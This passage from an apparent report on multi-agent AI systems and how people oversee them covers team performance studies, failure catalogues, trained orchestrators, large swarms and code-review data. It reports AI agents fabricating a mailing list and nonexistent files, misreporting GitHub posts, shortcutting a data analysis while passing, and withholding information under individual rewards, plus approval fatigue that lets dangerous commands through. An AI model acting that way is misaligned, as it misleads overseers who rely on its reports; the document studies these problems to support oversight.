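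The team also used far more computing. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help apply enough tokens to the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more tokens.

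Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets. The 2026 revision of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely. An orchestrator with sub-agents raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. One agent could study company filings while others covered news and operations. The same design cut the success rate on a planning game set in Minecraft from 57% to 28%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

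The best-supported result is that teams help little or not at all on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that threshold also holds for stronger models, fewer tasks will benefit from a team at equal cost as single agents improve.

This is consistent with Anthropic's account, because Kim and colleagues gave each trial an average of only 4,800 tokens. That fits easily into one context, so their teams didn't need the extra room that separate contexts provide. The orchestrators in both accounts were general models following prompts, and developers didn't begin training models for the role on a large scale until 2026.

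### How the teams fail

The best-known catalogue of failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, studied seven frameworks, including AutoGen. They built the catalogue by reading 150 traces, each a record of an agent team's whole run, with the help of expert annotators. The annotators' agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The NeurIPS version of the paper also includes a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces.

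The list has 14 types of failure in three categories. *System design issues* include ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers failures in how agents interact. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agent teams, briefly defines several of these, such as failing to share critical information and disregarding another agent's contributions. *Task verification* covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

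*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 200 traces put 42% of failures in the first category, 37% in the second and 21% in the third. These shares are rough because a failed run often has several interacting causes (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026).

An overseer who reads only the final answer may see no sign of a failed check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers, and the group talked a minority out of a correct view.

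The Berkeley researchers tried clearer roles and different orchestration, but neither was enough, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that covers an early version of their study. Cemri and colleagues don't expect better models to be enough either, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and reports that large models agreed almost completely and hardly ever corrected one another, while small models stayed more independent. But it is a position paper, and Kim and colleagues found that teams of stronger models succeeded more often. Both findings could be true if strong models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to accept the ones that remain.

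Kim and colleagues also compared how errors grow with and without a central coordinator. Their most striking figure is that errors grew 17.2 times among independent agents but only 4.4 times under an orchestrator. This factor doesn't count wrong answers, however. It estimates from the traces how much extra work coordination failures caused. To compare wrong answers, one can divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

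$$A = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. The last column of the table shows this value, calculated from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report.

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Error growth in traces | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
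| Peers in debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator and peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

In these terms, independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and a team under an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Error growth in the traces didn't predict performance once the researchers had accounted for the other measures of coordination. The independent design was easy to beat because it joined the agents' answers without comparing them. Agents that debated as equals did slightly better than those under an orchestrator, so the results support checking the answers more than they support putting a single agent in charge.

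Orchestrators did reduce one kind of error. Single agents failed to use information they already had in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% under an orchestrator. Combining several summaries can evidently restore some of what one agent overlooks, even though each summary leaves things out.

The growth in turns matters more for supervision. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ that a team of $n$ agents takes:

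$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the number of turns to read grows faster than the number of agents. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, which is almost 22 times as many as a single agent took. The researchers tested no team larger than nine, so the formula can't be relied on for groups of hundreds.

### A mailing list that never existed

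An error can take hold in a group of only four agents, even when people are watching. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation AI Digest, each agent has its own computer and internet access. The agents work without an orchestrator and share a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025 they set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, running for about two hours a day. After some changes to the group, the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

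According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The file seemed to confirm that the list existed, but its contents appeared to be missing, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover them.

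How the agents remember things helps explain why they kept going. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent in the Village takes 40 actions and then decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version. A note that "o3 says there is a list" can easily become "we have a list", with no trace of where the claim came from. AI Digest found that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into their own memories.

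Repetition also makes a false claim more convincing. In the model in *From Spark to Fire*, an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error as more of its neighbours repeat it. In a simple version, if each of $k$ neighbours has an independent chance $p$ of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$, one neighbour convinces the agent 30% of the time, and three neighbours convince it 66% of the time. In the Village, the three neighbours had all got the claim from the same place, so their agreement was no evidence that the list existed.

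Several people repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it. According to AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, whose model-written summary carries a warning about possible errors, o3 even reported digital fingerprints of files that weren't there. The timeline also quotes one of the Village's organisers correcting a similar belief about lost sign-ups. He told the agents that one of them had probably made it up and that they had all then recorded it in their memories.

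Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. After four days the agents accepted that the list had never existed. The party took place in a San Francisco park on 18 June, and 23 people came.

Few systems would be easier to supervise in real time. There were only four agents, they worked slowly and in public, and people could write to them at any moment. People noticed the error and said so in the chat, but their messages didn't remove the empty file or correct the false claim in each agent's memory. Deleting the file and correcting each memory would probably have worked better than arguing.

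About ten months later, agents in the Village repeatedly reported creating posts on the coding site GitHub that turned out not to exist. According to AI Digest, they then had to check which of more than 30 attempts to contact other agents were real.

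## Trained swarms and super-agents at scale, 2026

In 2025, people still wrote prompts telling an orchestrator when to delegate, how many sub-agents to start and what to put in a brief. In 2026, AI companies began training models to make these choices using *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what scored well.

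If a prompt tells an orchestrator to start three sub-agents, an overseer can read that instruction and change it. If the orchestrator learned the habit in training, there is no instruction to read, and the overseer can see the habit only in what the orchestrator does. The closest thing to a written rule is the formula used to score the orchestrator during training.

### An orchestrator trained to delegate

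Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a feature called Agent Swarm. Despite the name, it has a single orchestrator. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns during training for Agent Swarm, and the sub-agents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model. Moonshot's researchers kept them fixed because a score for the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents to adjust. A team can get the right answer even though one sub-agent blundered, or the wrong answer even though most did well.

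The training tasks included searching many sources at once, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent could hardly finish them within its limit on steps, but the prompts never told the model to work in parallel. For an answer $y$ to a task $x$, the orchestrator's reward was

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

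The last term scores the result. An orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting sub-agents. That reward alone would encourage it to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for completed sub-tasks. The researchers gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end only the result counted. No term rewards the orchestrator for leaving a record that a person can follow.

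Moonshot measures the length of a run in *critical steps*. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents. Only the slowest member of the group counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that sub-agent $i$ takes. Suppose the café chain's orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 6, 8 and 20 steps. The team takes 35 steps in total but only 21 critical ones. Splitting the 20-step job into two equal parts cuts the critical steps to 11, but splitting the 6-step job leaves them at 21.

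Moonshot limited critical steps rather than total steps, which teaches the orchestrator to finish quickly. But an overseer has to read every step. If the orchestrator takes one step and 100 sub-agents then take 15 steps each in parallel, the run has 16 critical steps and 1,501 steps to read.

In Moonshot's own tests, the swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a web-research test, and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. The single agent scored 74.9% when it simply discarded its accumulated context on running out of room, which cut the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. On WideSearch, in which agents collect many facts from the web to fill in a table, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its speed advantage grew as the target score rose.

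K2.5 could use up to 100 sub-agents. Its successor, released in April, can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.6*. In a run that reached both limits, each sub-agent would average about 13 steps, so an overseer could read any one transcript quickly but would have 300 to read.

### Agents that learned to write to one another

OpenAI has also trained agents to work with their peers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for AI systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, has described this in interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI. In June 2025 he compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because they worked in isolation. He thought researchers who tried to make them cooperate were giving them too much guidance.

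By 2026 OpenAI sometimes trained its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He mainly credits the eventual success to more general and capable models, which doesn't explain what OpenAI changed in the training. Most people first heard of the results when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

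A small academic experiment gives a much clearer picture of how agents can learn to cooperate. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four agents with no leader, roles or turns. All four were copies of one model. Each could send a message to one teammate or to all of them, and chose when to read what the others had sent. The whole team received a single reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

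$S$ is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 if none does. A successful team scores 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it, while a team that fails scores 0. The software ran eight separate teams on each problem and reinforced whatever the better teams had done differently.

In one task, each agent received a private number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. Trained teams succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, teams succeeded 13% of the time. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so the agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many never sent their own.

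Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he was wrong to expect managers to need years to work out how to organise agents. He argues that much of management exists because people have their own interests and hold back information, and that agents have far fewer of these problems. The silent agents in the experiment suggest that whether agents avoid these problems depends on what their training rewarded.

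The second task was to find the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, which any agent could do alone. Taking away the messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, because silent agents tended to try the same door first. Trained teams of six did about 7 points better than six agents searching separately. Larger groups searching separately nearly always found the exit too.

The list task gets harder as the team grows. If an agent receives and correctly records each teammate's number with probability $q$, it ends up with the full list with probability

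$$q^{N-1}$$

in a team of $N$. With $q = 0.95$, that is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen. The trained teams kept a clear lead over the other methods up to twelve agents, but every method struggled at sixteen.

By the end of training, about 80% of the teams in the list task had settled on one message from each agent to all the others, which an observer could follow easily. But each token reduced the reward, so training favoured short messages whether or not a person could understand them. Jha and colleagues also saw agents trust reports they hadn't verified, as the agents in the AI Village did with the mailing list. Their experiment used very small models and one training run for each condition, so it is a weak guide to what thousands of stronger agents would learn.

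### How well models run a team

SwarmBench is a more independent test of orchestrators. Gao and colleagues gave ten models the same framework and pool of sub-agents. Because the orchestrators couldn't use tools, their scores depended on how well they ran their teams. The test has 400 problems in eight tasks, each with its own scoring method. The single agents in the last column of the table are mostly small models from the sub-agent pool.

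| Task | Main skill | Best orchestrator | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | Splitting the work | 83.0 (GPT-5.4) | 31.6 |
| Downloading sets of files | Splitting the work | 87.8 (GPT-5.4) | 45.7 |
| Questions about many documents | Splitting the work | 48.8 (GPT-5.4) | 20.1 |
| Reviewing a paper from several angles | Delegating | 81.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 68.6 |
| Finding the cause of a system failure | Delegating | 10.0 (GPT-5.4) | 3.2 |
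| Treasure hunt on an unknown map | Delegating | 10.3 (GPT-5.4) | 2.1 |
| Writing a long survey article | Combining results | 58.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 33.4 |
| Wide web search | Combining results | 38.7 (GPT-5.4) | 8.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. They outscored the single agents partly because they are stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a fairer comparison because Gao and colleagues tested it in both roles. It averaged 33.1 with a team and 23.8 alone, but the team made it worse at downloading files and at finding the cause of a failure.

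Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten models, with an average of 32.8, despite its training as an orchestrator. It kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model, yet saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number. Moonshot trained Kimi in a different framework, where the orchestrator could also use tools, so its skill may not transfer well to other setups.

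Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how each orchestrator split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining scored lowest overall, and weaker models did especially badly at it. This is a problem for supervision, because a busy overseer is most likely to read only the combined answer.

The researchers improved results on several tasks by extracting lessons from past transcripts and adding them to the orchestrator's context. An overseer can read and correct these lessons because they are text, unlike habits learned in training. The tested models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current scores are probably higher.

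### Teams with built-in checks

One way to protect the final answer is to check each agent's output before another agent uses it. Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, built such checks into a system that designs a new team for every task:

1. A planner splits the task among several agents. It gives each one a role, a "contract" that sets out its inputs and outputs, and criteria for checking its work. The plan is a *directed acyclic graph*, which means that results pass forward from agent to agent and never in a loop.
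2. The system searches the web for information the agents will need, then writes their instructions and sets up their tools.
3. Before the team starts, software checks that each agent can run. A verifier, which is also a language model, simulates how the agent would respond to sample inputs. If a check fails, the system goes back to the step that caused the problem.
4. While the team works, the verifier checks every output before the next agent receives it.

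When an output fails a check, the system decides what kind of error it is. Suppose the cafés' team works out a payment of £1,200 instead of £1,000, and the verifier rejects it:

- The error is *local* if the agent that calculates the payment was told that 100 bags had arrived but ignored this. The system runs that agent again with feedback.
- The error is *upstream* if the agent that reads delivery notes passed on the wrong number. The system reruns that agent first, and then the calculation.
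- The error is *structural* if no agent had the job of reading delivery notes. The system redesigns that part of the team.

Using GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six tests of coding, mathematics and reading, 2.4 points more than the next-best method. On one of the reading tests, removing the checks made before the run lowered the score by 7.1 points, twice as much as removing the planning step. Xu and Tai ran each test only once, on short questions with known answers, and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. In those scores, the designs from Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 the model got by simply answering each question. Hu and colleagues' success with that method evidently doesn't extend to every model and test.

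The checks can miss errors because the system writes its own criteria. If the planner leaves out delivery notes, the criteria may leave them out too, and the £1,200 would pass every check. Before the team starts work, a person who knows the business could notice the omission in the plan, which is much shorter than the transcripts.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-documented large swarm worked on mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by finding that the equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the number of agents at roughly 10,000 and the cost in the "millions of dollars". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium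 Prize Problems* also gives 10,000, but takes the figure from OpenAI's announcement. Jha and colleagues write of tens of thousands of agents.

People did more of the organising than the word "swarm" suggests. According to OpenAI, its staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of help. Mollick notes that agents within each group exchanged ideas by themselves.

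The agents sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, or 8.5 every second. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, almost four years of full-time work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million.

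Nobody had to read all those messages to check the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step, and to verify it. But this checks only the proof, so it can't show whether an agent did something it shouldn't have while looking for it.

OpenAI may not have needed so many agents. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but that the company hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. Understanding AI also describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, in which most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. Given two hours, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer.

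Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how quickly the benefit of extra agents falls off. Economists often assume that $n$ workers make progress at a rate proportional to

$$n^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda = 1$ means that they never get in one another's way. Ord's estimate for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many agents would then work only 3 to 5 times as fast, while an overseer would have at least ten times as much to read.

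Some evidence suggests that teams of agents do more than save time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing power. On one task, only a team finished. Understanding AI cautions that these are a few examples and may not generalise.

Anthropic reports running about 30,000 agents at once on an internal platform. In another project, one engineer directed about 50 workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things from OpenAI's. A workflow can involve several agents, and 30,000 agents doing separate jobs would need far less coordination than 10,000 working on the same problem.

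Ordinary users can easily start small teams of agents. Mollick asked Codex for ideas for his newsletter, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

### Personal agents and Moltbook

Many people now have their own super-agent. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, was the first to become widely known. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots followed later in 2026. Users connect these agents to their email, financial records and other accounts, and talk to them through ordinary messaging apps. The agents keep working when nobody is watching and can start conversations with their users.

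Mollick gives two examples. Muse found he had an airline credit about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. Another agent found a wrong project number in an email he had sent his town about a permit, and drafted a correction. He isn't sure how it found the mistake.

The user of a personal agent is usually its only overseer, and the agent's main attraction is that the user doesn't have to watch it. At a company, risk and compliance staff would normally have to approve such a system. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve it themselves, whether or not they have thought about the risks. Consumers' agents are also beginning to act as customers of companies' services.

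Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and brought together agents with many different owners. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw. People could read the posts, but only agents were meant to write them. Within days the site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could get into the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was really a person with a script, so its posts are poor evidence of how agents behave by themselves.

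Moltbook had no common overseer. Its operator could delete posts or close the site but couldn't stop the agents from running. Owners could stop their own agents but couldn't see the instructions behind the posts those agents read. The café chain had every transcript when its swarm overpaid the supplier, but on Moltbook any transcripts were scattered among thousands of owners. Reid and colleagues call such a setting an *open environment*, where no central authority governs and the agents' owners have no reason to trust one another by default.

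### Few connected agents in ordinary firms

Most of these examples come from AI companies or enthusiasts. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents, and found that organisations seldom connect agents on purpose. Some of the firms' customer-service systems do pass work between agents, but very simply. One agent passes a query and the whole conversation to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist has everything the first agent knew, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Even the startups mostly sell agents with narrow tasks.

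Reid and colleagues present this small sample from a fast-moving market as a snapshot. Still, firms have good reasons to be cautious. Agents do best where software can check their output quickly, as it can with code and Lean proofs. Few other kinds of office work allow such a check, and a firm whose agents deal with customers must also protect its reputation and sometimes satisfy a regulator.

A firm can also end up with a multi-agent system by accident. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work for different employees and come across one another's work in shared documents, calendars and code. If one employee's agent enters 120 bags in a shared spreadsheet and another employee's agent uses that figure to pay the invoice, the two agents have worked together without either employee knowing.

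## How people supervise agents in practice, 2025 and 2026

Most research on how people supervise agents concerns software developers. They were among the first to use agents heavily, and their tools record every change and approval. They tend to oversee one or a few agents at a time, which is much easier than supervising a swarm.

### What developers check and what they skip

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them every day. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

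Hardly any of the people studied watched an agent while it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through didn't work well. One developer found that corrections didn't get the agent back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

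The developers put more effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. When they reviewed an agent's work, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A plan is much quicker to read than code, but the agent may not have followed it.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
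- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

The £1,200 coffee payment could have passed all four checks. The plan might say to compare the invoice, the order and the delivery note. The payment would also pass a test that checks whether it is within the order amount. Nothing about it looks odd, and two agents' notes agree on 120 bags.

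Some developers reviewed agents' work more strictly when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Several let the agent work freely on prototypes. Strict review was slow because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, so the developer had to read everything again.

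Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. The study also relies on what developers said they did, so it can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

### A laboratory that checks its agents' methods

A correct result can come from a bad method, and an overseer who looks only at the result won't notice. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Its researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary laboratory tasks. (Samir Passi is also an author of the developer study and of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the three accounts are not fully independent.)

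In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the team examined how the agent had reached it, they found that it had used data from only one fly.

Suppose five flies sped up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light came on. The average is 5, and an agent that looked only at the third fly would also report 5. If it had looked at a different fly, it would have reported 1, 3, 7 or 9. Because the answer was right, only an audit of the method could reveal that the agent had ignored four of the flies.

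Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". The lead researcher, Ryo, checked the analysis with a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong.

Passi and Singh use this plot to argue that live monitoring should show a few telling signs instead of everything an agent does. But the plot can't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. The team also examined runs after they had finished, so the example is better evidence of what to look for than of whether anyone could spot it in time.

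The researchers also argued about steering, or how much to tell an agent before it starts. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. With too little guidance the agent might misread the task, but with too much the researchers would be testing their own method instead of the agent's. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used fewer tokens, which surprised Ryo. Outside a test, giving away the method does no harm, but writing it down takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

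Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. Organisations also have to give overseers the time and authority to act, or the overseers will take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented.

### When the output doubles

That time is scarce when agents help everyone produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes, that went into the company's code. A colleague normally reviews each one first. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new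 ones as written by AI.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code to read more than doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

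The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught few serious errors, or automated reviewers caught those errors instead. Any damage may also be slow to appear, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

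Human review is also becoming less common in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for much of it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Because this group's rate was already low in 2024, agents can't explain all of the difference between them and other developers.

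### Oversight saturation

*Oversight saturation* is the state in which agents produce more than their overseers can examine, so that review becomes nominal. If $n$ items arrive each day, a proper review of one takes $t$ minutes and the overseers have $H$ minutes between them, the share they can review properly is at most

$$s = \frac{H}{nt}$$

whenever $nt$ is greater than $H$. Suppose two of the café chain's managers each have five hours a day to check payments, at 3 minutes per payment. They have 600 minutes, enough for 200 payments. If the agents make 600 payments a day, the managers can properly check a third of them.

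They could let the queue grow, leave 400 payments unchecked or spend one minute on each. The software company showed signs of all three. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to final acceptance. The company also began to approve some changes automatically, and reviewers approved more changes without comment. Rushed reviews are the hardest to detect, because the chain's records would still show 600 approvals for 600 payments.

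The most direct remedy is to limit how much people have to review. The chain would hold new payments once the managers had 200 to check that day, or hire more managers. It would lose some of the speed the agents were meant to provide. He and colleagues recommend a softer version, in which a company plans its review capacity as carefully as its output, sets targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and monitors which code people no longer look at. Their study shows why a company might want such a policy but doesn't test one.

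Companies can also match the amount of review to the risk of a change. According to He and colleagues, they should decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, likewise treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating human attention.

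These figures show that developers use the method, but they don't measure whether it picks out the right changes. It works best when a single action is plainly dangerous, such as deleting a database. It would have done little for the coffee swarm, because the message "120 bags ordered" was true and posting it on a shared board was a low-risk action.

### Approving without reading

Even an overseer with enough time can stop paying attention. For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sealed-off environment, which takes work to set up, or by turning the prompts off, which is usually unsafe.

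Many Claude Code users chose convenience over checking each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

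That figure alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

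The fall is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for some of it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the experiment measures how often people miss an agent's dangerous action, which interviews can't do.

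Users pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. This gives some support to *batch review*, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person reviews it all at once. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step. A good plan also doesn't protect against an agent that departs from it, as the one in the fly laboratory did.

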